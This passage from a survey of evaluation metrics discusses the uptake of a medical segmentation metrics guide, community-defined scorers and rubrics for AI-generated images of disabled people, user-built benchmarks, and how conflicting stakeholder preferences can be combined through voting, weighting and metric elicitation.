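Urooj and colleagues conclude that the guide hasn't reached this field, citing four papers published after it, none of which used HD95 or recall as a main metric. But their table is a little more encouraging, because the only two of its 27 papers to report HD95 are among those four, and the only one with a significance test is a fifth recent paper, from 2026. If the two papers with HD95 had been spread at random over the 27, both would have been among the latest five only about 3 per cent of the time.

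That is only two papers, and we don't know whether their authors had read the guide. Another of the later papers appeared at a conference in January 2024, so its authors must have finished their experiments before the guide's journal version came out. There is no sign of progress on recall, since both papers that reported it date from 2023.

These researchers seem to have chosen their metrics more by copying earlier papers than by following the panel. The 2020 paper on a model called PraNet reported six metrics on five datasets, and more than a dozen later papers used the same template with few changes. The developers clearly care about edges, since many of them train their models with a loss that gives pixels near an edge up to six times the normal weight, but they don't report a direct measure of edge accuracy. As with accuracy and PSNR, researchers probably keep using the old metrics partly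 so that they can compare their scores with those in earlier papers.

Reviews of neighbouring fields give a similar picture, though neither compares papers from before and after the guide:

- *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence for brain tumor MRI* examined the metrics in 61 studies. Seventeen reported Dice, and four reported a measure of edges such as HD95.
- *Publicly Available Datasets for Artificial Intelligence in Neurosurgery* found that 48 per cent of studies on outlining structures used accuracy, which can be high even for a program that marks nothing if the structure is small.

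Other expert bodies have been quicker to respond. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, refers readers to the Metrics Reloaded tool and recommends reporting normalised surface distance alongside Dice. This could eventually influence authors, especially if reviewers start asking for it. The survey of 138 competitions ended in 2022, so it can only serve as a baseline for changes among competition organisers.

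Even researchers who adopt the recommended metrics may not get comparable scores. Urooj and colleagues found that widely used software libraries calculated HD95 values that differed by up to 16 pixels. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (2024) attributes such differences to how each tool extracts the edge of a structure, and criticises the guide for noting the problem without saying how to resolve it. The guide's team did publish reference code for all its metrics, which would help if everyone used it.

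### How much is expert agreement worth?

Agreement among a panel of experts doesn't show that their recommendations are right. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the best metrics for a given task, so they had nothing to check their recommendations against. They rely on the Delphi process, public feedback, and worked examples in which they applied their guide to a range of medical and biological tasks. The examples show that the guide gives usable answers, but they don't establish its validity, because nobody compared those answers with what happened to patients.

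Some of the advice hardly needs a vote, since anyone can check the arithmetic of the Dice score. Agreement matters more where arithmetic doesn't settle the question. For grading disease severity, most medical imaging researchers used a statistic called weighted kappa, but the panel preferred expected cost for its mathematical properties. Researchers could test such choices by comparing both metrics with doctors' judgements, much as machine translation researchers do every year with their own metrics.

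Agreeing on metrics can be useful even when the metrics are imperfect. *A Conceptual Framework for Applying Ethical Principles of AI to Medical Practice* argues that a standard set allows fair comparisons and saves researchers unnecessary experiments. But a shared metric isn't always enough to make results comparable. The polyp researchers already had one, but Urooj and colleagues found that these researchers divided their images into training and test sets in at least five incompatible ways, so many of their Dice scores weren't comparable.

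Panels also partly select themselves. The first 30 members came from the groups that had started the project, and people who think the exercise is misguided are unlikely to spend two years on it. The core team also wrote the questions, which gave it a lot of influence over what the panel could agree on. In its favour, the panel more than doubled in size and changed the guide in response to outsiders. But only 186 people completed the survey, most of them choosing the one-click version, even though the main public announcement was displayed more than 42,000 times on Twitter.

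Patients seem to have been largely absent from the panel. Its published breakdown has no category for them, and only about five of the 73 members had a purely clinical background. Their absence probably did little harm to many of the decisions, since few patients have a view on how to measure the distance between two outlines.

Patients' absence matters more for deciding how many unnecessary procedures are worth accepting to find one more polyp, because patients have to live with the result. Under the guide, users state this balance themselves in the fingerprint, which leaves room for patients' views. But the user is usually a researcher, and nothing in the process requires the researcher to ask patients.

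## How can users and affected people define a metric?

Patients had little part in Metrics Reloaded, but some researchers start with the people a system affects. Several study AI-made pictures of disabled people. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people discussed such pictures. Image generators kept reducing each disability to the same few stock figures. Common automatic metrics measure whether a picture matches its prompt or looks attractive, so a stereotyped picture can still score well.

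People can influence a metric by helping to define the concept it measures, choosing the examples that illustrate it, rating the system's outputs, or deciding whether and how the scores are used. Most projects offer only some of these options.

### Photographs as a definition

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an attempt to turn a community's wishes into an automatic metric. Researchers, most of them at Microsoft, worked with three disability organisations. One represents people with vision impairments in Kenya, and the other two represent people with dwarfism, one in Kenya and one in the United States.

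The goal was "preferred representation", the way a community wants AI-made images to portray it. This involves more than avoiding errors. The Kenyan blindness organisation wanted braille devices that looked right, but it also wanted images of blind people studying and working, because some people in Kenya think there is little point in educating blind children when their job prospects are poor.

Each organisation defined its preferences by building a Community Library, a method from *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026). A library holds about 400 real photographs, sorted into three to five themes that the community chose, such as education or employment. Each photograph has a written description and labels for the details that matter.

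A community lead from each organisation ran the process. One of the organisations represents more than 3,000 learners with vision impairments at 250 Kenyan schools and colleges. It began with a workshop for 16 people with vision impairments, then made field trips to urban and rural schools. More than 50 community members helped to produce and review photographs. After three months, the lead could explain what the community wanted the pictures to show, such as learners with their hands in the right position on a device, studying alongside sighted classmates. A respectful picture of a believable Kenyan classroom could deserve a high rating even if the braille machine was slightly wrong.

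Photographs let people show what they want without breaking it into a list of features. But an outsider has to work out why each photograph was chosen, and a written definition would be easier to dispute.

### From one person's ratings to a scorer

A set of photographs can't score a new image by itself, so the researchers used the libraries to train a model:

1. They picked 100 descriptions from each library and gave them to three image generators of differing quality, for a planned total of 300 images per community.
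2. They removed offensive images, such as a blind person in a blindfold or a person with dwarfism drawn as an elf, and tried to generate acceptable replacements.
3. The community lead rated each remaining image from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).
4. The researchers trained a copy of Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small model that takes both images and text, to predict the ratings. They call the result a Community Scorer.

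The researchers changed the third step because the leads struggled with early versions. They had asked the leads, who found many pairs hard to compare, which of two images was better. One image might portray a disabled adult as a child while the other left out the disability altogether, and the two were equally bad. The leads also couldn't consistently separate how an image represented people from how well the generator had drawn it, so they gave each image a single overall rating.

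To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 simpler prompts per community, such as "A blind person cooking", and generated new images. The same leads rated 90 to 120 of these images per community. The table shows how well each metric's ranking of the images agreed with the lead's, as measured by Kendall's tau.

| Metric | Vision impairment, Kenya | Dwarfism, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
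| CLIPScore (match between image and prompt) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 (general human preferences) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| CAIRE (cultural relevance) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore (match, as judged by a model) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without the lead's ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Ignoring ties, the American organisation's scorer ordered about 75 per cent of image pairs the same way as the lead, while the Kenyan blindness organisation's scorer did so for only 61 per cent.

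The clearest result is that Phi-4 trained on the lead's ratings did significantly better than untrained Phi-4 for all three communities. The two versions differed only in this training, so a few hundred ratings evidently contain information that the general model lacked. One organisation supplied fewer than the planned 300 ratings, and the researchers describe its scorer as unreliable.

The advantage over LLaVAScore, the best existing metric overall, is less certain. The p-values for the three communities were 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03. Because making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, the researchers required a p-value below about 0.017, which none of the differences met. All three differences were in the same direction, so the advantage may well be real, but the samples were too small to establish it.

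### Is one rater enough?

One person rated both the training and test images, so the test measures how well a scorer predicts that person's ratings. The result applies to the community only if those ratings represent the community's views.

The researchers deliberately chose a single rater. They argue that the leads had earned the authority to speak for their communities through months of consultation, and that their ratings reflected priorities the community had negotiated. That is a reasonable way to appoint a representative, but a representative can still be tired, inconsistent or mistaken about what others think. The researchers could check for these problems by having a few dozen other members rate the same images independently.

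One lead, from the Kenyan blindness organisation, rated some of the images again six months later as a consistency check. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements are penalised more than small ones. The scorer's agreement with that lead on the test images was 0.24 on the same scale, so the lead's inconsistency explains only part of the scorer's weak performance.

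Several of the lead's ratings fell the second time because the lead noticed problems such as a blindfold or an implausible guide dog. The researchers see this as a sign that the lead's judgement had become more refined. If they are right, the scorer learned from the less careful ratings.

The Kenyan organisation wanted better images partly so that the public would take blind people's education seriously. Nobody measured whether images with high scores change anyone's mind, and even a perfect prediction of the lead's ratings wouldn't show whether they do.

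### Filtering images

The researchers also tried the scorers as filters that discard any image with a predicted rating below 4. Untrained Phi-4 let through 95 to 100 per cent of images regardless of quality. Depending on the community, the Community Scorers kept only 20 to 50 per cent of the images that the lead had rated 1 or 2, and 69 to 90 per cent of those rated 4 or 5, so they also discarded up to 31 per cent of the good images.

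Suppose a generator produces 50 good and 50 bad images. A filter in this range would keep 35 to 45 of the good ones and 10 to 25 of the bad ones. It would reduce the share of bad images that users see from half to between about 18 and 42 per cent.

How much the lost images matter depends on the use. A company that filters pictures before showing them to a user can easily generate another one. The researchers also suggest using scorers to filter training data, where the loss could be more serious because good images of people with dwarfism may already be scarce. The researchers chose the cut-off of 4, but a community might prefer a different balance, and choosing it doesn't require technical knowledge.

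To protect the leads, researchers removed the most offensive images before the leads saw them, so the scorers had little chance to learn that such images deserve the lowest rating. The researchers warn that the scorers are not validated for detecting extreme harm. This would matter more if a developer trained an image generator to earn high scores, since training could push it towards images unlike any the leads had rated.

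### Written criteria

A community can also state its criteria in words, so people can see why an image failed. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues ran hour-long online workshops with 27 people. Ten were blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine came from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group discussed pictures of two objects that mattered to its culture, such as a guide cane or a racing boat, and listed what a good picture must show.

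The researchers condensed the answers into short lists of yes-or-no criteria. A guide cane, for example, must be long and straight, have white sections and a tip, and not look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane. An image passes only if it meets every criterion.

Many of the criteria came from using the objects. Participants from Tamil Nadu explained that the leather straps on a mridangam drum are needed to tune it. One participant from Kerala said of the region's white and gold saree, "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree". When GPT-4o wrote criteria by itself, those for the saree were fairly good, but those for a braille notetaker required a visual display, which a blind user can't see.

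Other criteria expressed what participants wanted. Braille notetakers may have either a standard keyboard or a braille one, but blind participants preferred pictures of the braille version because it draws attention to tactile culture and fits their campaign for public investment in accessible technology. Even complete information about notetakers wouldn't determine which version to show. The case for participation therefore rests on what communities want as well as on what they know and developers don't.

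When a researcher applied the criteria by hand, the results matched the participants' majority judgement on more than 80 per cent of the workshop images. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak test, because the same judgements had gone into writing the criteria.

They then had GPT-4o apply the criteria to 300 new images, 50 of each object, and compared its verdicts with those of the researcher who had led the relevant workshops. The two agreed on 78 to 88 per cent of images. That sounds good until we compare it with a judge that rejects everything:

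| Object | Approved by researcher | Approved by GPT-4o | Agreement between them | Agreement if the judge rejected every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

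For five of the six objects, rejecting every image would have matched the researcher at least as often as GPT-4o did. For example, the researcher approved none of the boat images, while GPT-4o approved 17 per cent of them. GPT-4o separates good images from bad to some extent, but overall agreement, like accuracy, measures this poorly.

GPT-4o was almost always right about whether a cane was white, but it agreed with the researcher on the arrangement of braille dots only 39 per cent of the time. Participants often cared most about features like the dot arrangement, so the workshops may have produced a sound definition that the automatic judge failed to apply. When criteria are written down, developers can see which ones the judge applies poorly and have people assess those instead.

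### Users' own questions and goals

People who use a chatbot can also write the questions used to test it. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what makes an answer good. They then paid 15 speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write 810 questions they might put to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. These questions are unlike exam questions. One person with dengue fever asked whether eating papaya leaves would help, as some people say, and another asked how to manage diabetes without tablets.

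Twenty-three speakers, including 12 of the question writers, then judged answers from three models on clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness. They also chose which of two answers they preferred.

Two models also scored the same answers, but their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human scores, which means they accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation. The models gave nearly everything high marks, while people were stricter about missing information and weak language. People and GPT-4o agreed on which chatbot was worst but not on which was best, so a team relying on GPT-4o would have chosen a different chatbot from the one users preferred.

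The raters said accuracy was hard to assess, and a wrong answer about papaya leaves could still be clear, complete and reassuring. Hamna and colleagues recommend separate criteria for medical experts. The organisations had also wanted chatbots to ask for missing details before giving advice, but the test covered only single replies and the four criteria didn't include this.

In some settings, only the user knows what counts as success. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation along with its purpose, how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week trial, 26 students submitted reports, and the researchers could analyse 194 of these reports.

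The average rating was 4.19, but the researchers counted 45 conversations, or 23 per cent, as failures because the student's comments or rating suggested an unmet goal. One student rated a conversation 4 and wrote that the answers were "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". Conversations in which the student sent a follow-up message failed 30 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for single exchanges. A company that counts longer conversations as engagement could therefore be counting students' attempts to get a usable answer.

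The students chose which conversations to submit, so the 23 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT fails. Harder tasks may also need more messages and fail more often, whatever the chatbot does. The trial does show that a satisfaction score can hide problems that the same user will describe when asked.

Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, propose something similar for people who communicate through speech devices. The user would report what they meant to convey, listeners would report what they understood, and the user would decide what counts as success. A general measure of how natural a voice sounds could miss what matters to the user, since some disabled people want a voice that is audibly disabled. The paper doesn't report a trial of this proposal.

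Users can design a whole metric, though this is harder than rating an answer. In *Recommend Me?* (Smith, Satwani and colleagues, 2024), six content creators and seven dating-app users met in four focus groups to discuss how recommendation algorithms treated them. They began with experiences of unfairness, then moved on to goals and definitions. Each participant then proposed at least one metric, saying what data it needed, which groups to compare and what result would count as fair.

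Both kinds of participant complained about too little exposure and about too much. If the metric only counted how many people see a profile, too much exposure would look like an improvement. Earlier research found, for example, that LGBTQ+ people can receive hateful messages when a dating app shows their profiles to people outside their stated preferences.

Many participants were unsure how the algorithms worked, so they found it hard to say whether they had been treated fairly. Smith and colleagues also found that participants' ideas of fairness could conflict with each other or with the platform's aims. They discuss what might happen if a platform adopted the participants' metrics, but they didn't test the metrics on a platform. The study therefore shows that users can propose metrics, but not whether they would work.

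### Who decided what?

The projects gave people influence at different steps:

| Project | Concept | Examples | Ratings | Use of the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Scorers | Each organisation, through its library | Organisations chose the photographs, and researchers chose the test prompts | One lead per organisation | Organisations control access to their photographs, but researchers set the filter's cut-off |
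| Johnson and colleagues | Participants suggested criteria, and researchers chose which to keep | Researchers, some of them from the communities | Participants in the workshops, then a researcher and GPT-4o | Researchers |
| Hamna and colleagues | Health organisations advised, and researchers settled the criteria | Paid users wrote the questions | Paid users | Researchers |
| Smith and colleagues | Participants | Participants described their own experiences | None | Not tested |
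| Ojewale and colleagues | Researchers designed the form | Students chose the conversations | Students, with researchers classifying the failures | Left for future projects |

The column on use has the least in it. The Community Scorers project went furthest in letting organisations define the concept, but no organisation could require an image company to use its scorer. Ojewale and colleagues admit that their form falls short of their own idea of community-centred evaluation, which would let a community set the questions. They suggest designing future forms with the participants.

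### Who speaks for a community?

None of these groups is representative. Johnson and colleagues recruited through their own networks and do not claim to speak for everyone in Kerala or every blind person in Britain. Most participants in the fairness study were white women. The Indian health organisations often work with poor and rural people, but the question writers were between 19 and 36, all but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. An older villager who has never used a chatbot might ask different questions and struggle with different answers.

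Organisations can reach more people than a workshop can, but they have their own priorities and may not reflect the views of people who never joined. Their representatives may also come from outside the community. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with the same three organisations as the Community Scorers project. They report in *Terms of Care* that only two of the three project leads belonged to the disability community they represented.

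Agreement within a group can hide minority views. In the cultural workshops, participants disagreed on a third of the images. The researchers dropped contested criteria, including one about red reflective tape on guide canes. An image can then pass with or without the tape, which in practice favours those who found it acceptable. Johnson and colleagues warn that leaving out contested points risks repeating the dominant view, and they suggest further discussion or measures that allow more than one right answer.

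One reply to these criticisms is that the alternatives also reflect particular people's views. Anonymous crowd workers often don't know the culture they are judging, and a general model may have learned mostly from Western images. The mistake about the braille display suggests that even ten blind people can catch something a leading model missed. That is a good reason to ask ten people rather than none, but it doesn't show that ten people, or one lead, are enough to define a score for a whole community.

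### Pay and power

These projects paid participants unevenly. The five Indian health organisations received nothing, although their advice shaped the whole benchmark. The question writers earned 10 rupees per question, or about 540 rupees each on average. Johnson and colleagues paid British participants £75 and Indian participants 500 rupees, which was then less than £5. Lower living costs in India can explain only part of that difference. The students who tested MonitrLLM entered a raffle for six $50 gift cards, an average of about $12 per person. In the Community Scorers project, each disability organisation's contract included financial support.

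Hamna and colleagues reply that they kept the interviews short because the health organisations had little time, and that they plan to pay the organisations in future. Asking less of people is considerate, but it also gives them less influence. An organisation that gives a few hours of advice at the start can't easily object when the researchers reduce that advice to four criteria.

Johnson and colleagues openly describe their workshops as consultation, since they asked people for their preferences once and kept control of the results. They warn that this can become exploitative if researchers misuse the results or pay too little, and that participants may never see better images in return. They defend the approach on practical grounds, because a company whose model serves the whole world would have to work with thousands of communities and couldn't run months of meetings with each. They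 suggest that a company could have a model draft criteria, ask community members to check them, and hold full workshops where the draft is badly wrong. This would save time, but a draft influences what people think to ask for, and the workshops were where participants explained their deeper reasons.

Teleki and colleagues use the term "diversity-washing" for superficial inclusion that hides unequal power or bypasses a community's consent. For example, a company could advertise that disabled people helped design its metric and then ignore the scores. None of these studies gives participants a way to prevent that.

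Licences can give communities some control over how others use their data. Choksi and colleagues helped the three disability organisations write their own terms for their photographs. Each organisation's lead took part in a 90-minute webinar on copyright and data, then chose a standard Creative Commons licence and adapted it. They could permit some uses, forbid others, such as pornography or surveillance, and add a statement of the community's values. The organisations have reason to worry about misuse, since people have used image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content.

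A licence helps only if someone can detect violations and act on them, and concerns about monitoring and enforcement remained. A small charity in Kenya would struggle to find out whether a foreign company had trained on its photographs, let alone take the company to court. Controlling the photographs also doesn't let an organisation control how a company uses a score.

Some communities avoid this problem by building the technology themselves. Teleki and colleagues point to Masakhane, a network of Africans who develop language technology for African languages, and to Te Hiku Media, which develops speech recognition for and by Māori people. A group that builds its own system can decide which metric to use and when to stop using it. But the group also has to find money, data and engineers, and its choices won't bind the large companies whose products most of its members may still use.

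## What if users, developers and others want different things measured?

Even a community that agrees on a metric usually shares its technology with people who want something else. In *Visibility Allocation Systems*, Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues (2025) describe companies as mainly interested in future revenue, users in being satisfied over time, and legislators in the effects on society. Consulting all three groups may not produce an agreed ranking of systems, let alone an agreed metric.

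### A vote that goes in circles

Suppose a company has three versions of the captioning app. Version A runs a large, expensive model. Version B runs a cheap model and shows its best guess even when confidence is low. Version C leaves a gap when confidence is low, so it rarely misquotes anyone, but the user has less to read.

| Version | Questions deaf users can answer afterwards | Computing cost per hour | Misquotes of hearing colleagues per hour |
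|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $0.40 | 5 |
| B | 85% | $0.10 | 8 |
| C | 75% | $0.15 | 2 |

If each group cares only about its own column, users rank the versions A, B, C; developers rank them B, C, A; and colleagues rank them C, A, B. Users and colleagues then prefer A to B, users and developers prefer B to C, and developers and colleagues prefer C to A. Whichever version the company releases, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative.

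Voting in two rounds would produce a winner, but the winner would depend on which two options were compared first. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other ways of combining rankings have problems too. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, restate his theorem for benchmarks. With at least three options and two voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

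- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always gives a consistent overall ranking, without cycles.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- Whether A or B comes out ahead depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

Majority voting can produce cycles, where model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but the order of A and B can then depend on which other models are included. This is why adding weak models to a leaderboard can change its leader.

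### When Arrow's theorem applies

The theorem applies when people combine rankings and ignore how far apart the options are. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, therefore separate benchmarks that combine rankings from benchmarks that combine numerical scores. Suppose the three groups rate each version from 0 to 10:

| Version | Users | Developers | Colleagues | Total |
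|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 2 | 19 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |

The rankings are the same as before, but now B wins. Adding a fourth version wouldn't change the order of these three, as long as everyone kept the same ratings.

This works only if a point means the same for everybody. If a point from a colleague stood for twice as much benefit or harm, the colleagues' ratings should count double, and C would beat B by 27 to 21. Arrow thought such comparisons of people's welfare were meaningless. The economist Amartya Sen argued that they may be justified, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Measuring physical quantities doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide how many dollars one misquote is worth.

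Rankings can also combine well if all the versions lie on a line, such as from cheapest to most accurate, and each voter has a favourite point on it and likes versions less the further they are from that point. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then can't produce a cycle. When there are three versions, nobody ranks the middle one last. In the captioning example every version is some group's last choice, so no such line exists. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau, 2025) makes the same point about Condorcet's cycle.

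Gordienko and colleagues checked how common cycles are by treating metrics as voters. They used older language models' results on the 57 subjects of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter output. Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter output.

They found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched many combinations of metrics to find one. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94 per cent of the time. This fell to 81 per cent when only one of three metrics measured accuracy and the others measured speed and length. Cycles therefore seem uncommon, although they occur more often when metrics measure very different things. We don't know how often they occur between groups of people.

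### What 837 people wanted from a job-matching system

In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) asked crowdworkers in the United States to judge an imaginary system that predicts whether employers will hire job applicants. They recruited the participants in December 2022 and kept 837 of the 1,100 who responded, excluding, for example, those who failed attention checks.

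Each participant saw a table of ten applicants, with their race (Black or White), their expertise (high or low), whether they had been hired, and the predictions of two models. The models differed on only two applicants. Participants picked the better model, and did this 20 times with different tables. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to accuracy and six other metrics:

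- Sensitivity is the share of hired applicants whom the model had recommended.
- Specificity is the share of rejected applicants whom the model had not recommended.
- Precision is the share of recommended applicants who were hired.
- Disparate impact compares how often the model recommends Black and White applicants.
- Equality of opportunity makes the same comparison among applicants who were hired.
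- "Counterfactual fairness", as the study defines it, is the share of all applicants who had high expertise and got a recommendation.

An algorithm then sorted the participants into five groups, putting those with similar weights together. The last column lists attributes that were at least 25 per cent more common in each group than in the whole sample.

| People | Favoured | Gave low weight to | Attributes (share in group, share in sample) |
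|---|---|---|---|
| 377 | Specificity | Precision | None |
| 368 | Precision | Specificity | None |
| 41 | Equality of opportunity, counterfactual fairness | Disparate impact | Over five years of programming (56%, 35%) |
| 29 | Nothing clearly | Counterfactual fairness, equality of opportunity, most performance metrics | Non-white (21%, 11%), income of $75,000 or more (41%, 33%), over five years of programming (45%, 35%) |
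| 22 | Disparate impact, specificity | Equality of opportunity, sensitivity | Income of $75,000 or more (64%, 33%), aged 45 or over (27%, 14%), employee (64%, 47%), non-white (18%, 11%), two years of college or less (32%, 20%) |

The two largest groups, which made up 89 per cent of participants, showed no particular interest in fairness metrics. If a company averaged everyone's weights, the views of the other 92 people would nearly disappear. Employers and employees were also spread fairly evenly across the two largest groups, so a company that consulted one representative of employers and one of employees could easily miss the main disagreement.

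The links with personal attributes are much less certain. The group of 22 included four non-white people, compared with about two expected by chance. Seven overlapping metrics are also hard to separate using only 20 choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which examines what people reward in chatbot answers, reports that personal weights estimated from short histories were hard to reproduce. The split between precision and specificity could be partly an artefact, because a model improves on both when it recommends fewer people who don't get hired.

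The sample was also unusual. Of the participants, 89 per cent were White and 94.8 per cent said they had built a machine learning model, and nobody's job depended on the answers.

### A procedure for several groups

Researchers who study recommender systems have proposed a way to include more than one group from the start. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, set out four steps:

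1. Identify the stakeholders. The evaluators start with the organisation that runs the system, the people who receive recommendations and the people who provide the items, then ask them who else is affected.
2. Find out what each group values, and turn this into specific goals. The evaluators can stop interviewing a group when further interviews reveal nothing new.
3. Choose metrics for these goals, and ask members of each group whether the results reflect what they meant.
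4. If the decision requires a single verdict, choose a way to combine the metrics.

The evaluators can return to an earlier step, for instance if an interview reveals a group they had missed.

One example is a system that recommends job candidates to recruiters. Recruiters want to work efficiently, job seekers may want better pay, and companies want to fill positions quickly. The government wants to prevent discrimination, so it might compare how often recruiters contact qualified men and qualified women. If they contact 30 of 100 qualified men and 18 of 100 qualified women, the gap is 12 percentage points. A system that saves recruiters more time could have a wider gap, and a metric based only on their time wouldn't show it.

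Another example is a metric for a musician who wants to build an audience on a streaming service. It counts the people outside the musician's regular audience who were recommended a song and played it to the end, then divides that count by the size of the regular audience. A singer with 200 regular listeners scores 0.15 if 30 other people do this. Burke and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't prove that the audience is growing, since a new listener may never return.

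These examples are hypothetical, so they show how the procedure could work rather than whether it leads to better decisions. Burke and colleagues leave open who should have the final say over a system. They also cite research in which practitioners had little freedom to consult widely, even when they thought it would help.

### Finding a person's metric from their choices

Asking people for exact weights is difficult. A doctor may know that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm without being able to say how many times worse. Metric elicitation tries to work this out by asking the doctor to choose between pairs of diagnostic models. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, introduced the method. Its simplest metric is

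score = (1 − t) × true positives + t × true negatives

Both counts are shares of all patients, and t is a weight between 0 and 1. A low t means finding ill patients matters more than avoiding false alarms. The weight t is also the threshold in net benefit, the lowest risk of illness at which the doctor would act.

Suppose a doctor's t is 0.15, but neither the doctor nor the researcher knows this. In each question, one model finds ten more ill patients than the other but also raises more false alarms. The researcher sets the number of false alarms so that someone whose t is in the middle of the remaining range would find the two models equally good.

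| Question | Extra false alarms for ten more ill patients found | Does the doctor accept them? | Remaining range for t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Yes | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 30 | Yes | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 70 | No | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 43 | Yes | 0.125 to 0.188 |
| 5 | 54 | Yes | 0.125 to 0.156 |

Each answer halves the range, so five answers reduce it to 1/32 of its original width. The published algorithm instead compares the best available models for five values of t and needs four comparisons to halve the range, so it takes 20 comparisons to reach the same precision.

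The method assumes that the doctor cares only about how many answers a model gets right and wrong, and not, for example, about which patients the errors affect. It assumes a constant exchange rate, so that the hundredth false alarm is as bad as the first. It also needs good estimates of each patient's risk to construct the models for comparison. It assumes that the doctor answers consistently unless two models are almost equally good. In the simple search above, a careless answer to the first question would permanently exclude the right value.

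Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method only with simulated answers, although some of their experiments used real medical data. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tried it on ten people, who compared imaginary cancer tests. They then checked each person's metric by asking 15 more questions. The metric predicted more than 85 per cent of the answers for each of nine people, and 73 per cent for the tenth.

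That is encouraging, but the study had no baseline. All ten people thought missed cancers were worse than false alarms, so a single typical weight might have predicted many of the answers too. The participants were between 25 and 28, and half said they had no knowledge of health care, so the results may not apply to doctors or cancer patients.

The participants' weights differed widely. One person's metric implied accepting fewer than two false alarms to find one more cancer, while two others' metrics implied accepting about 31. Even if elicitation measures each person's preference perfectly, someone still has to decide whose preference to use.

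Related methods have also been tried on people:

- *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) covers explanations that tell people what they would need to change to get a different decision. Personal metrics learned from users' choices predicted which explanations they preferred with 84 per cent accuracy.
- *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) used choices to estimate people's priorities for heart transplants. Those who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them.

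More complicated metrics require asking people more questions, so their patience matters. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) added features such as money and delay, which a caption metric would need. The method took 120 to 200 questions, and they tested it only on synthetic data. One alternative is to ask fewer questions and accept a less precise answer. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes keeping every set of weights that fits a person's choices instead of picking one.

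### Four ways to settle a conflict

Once the groups have their metrics, there are at least four ways to use them together. Applied to the captioning app, they can lead to different choices:

| Method | Result for the captioning app | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| One weighted score | B with equal weights, C if colleagues count double | Whoever sets the weights and the rating scale |
| Several scores side by side | No automatic winner | Whoever makes the final choice |
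| One target, with limits on the others | A, B or C, depending on the limits | Whoever chooses the target and the limits |
| A separate metric for each community | Each group can name a different winner | Each community, over its own definition of quality |

A weighted score is clear and developers can optimise it, but it can hide a serious loss for one group behind a large gain for another. The weights can also look more neutral than they are. *WebCoderBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-built web applications, takes its weights from an internal survey with an industrial partner. That is better than guessing, but it gives the people surveyed a say over what counts as quality for everyone else. A platform that combines engagement with satisfaction also has to choose how much weight to give each.

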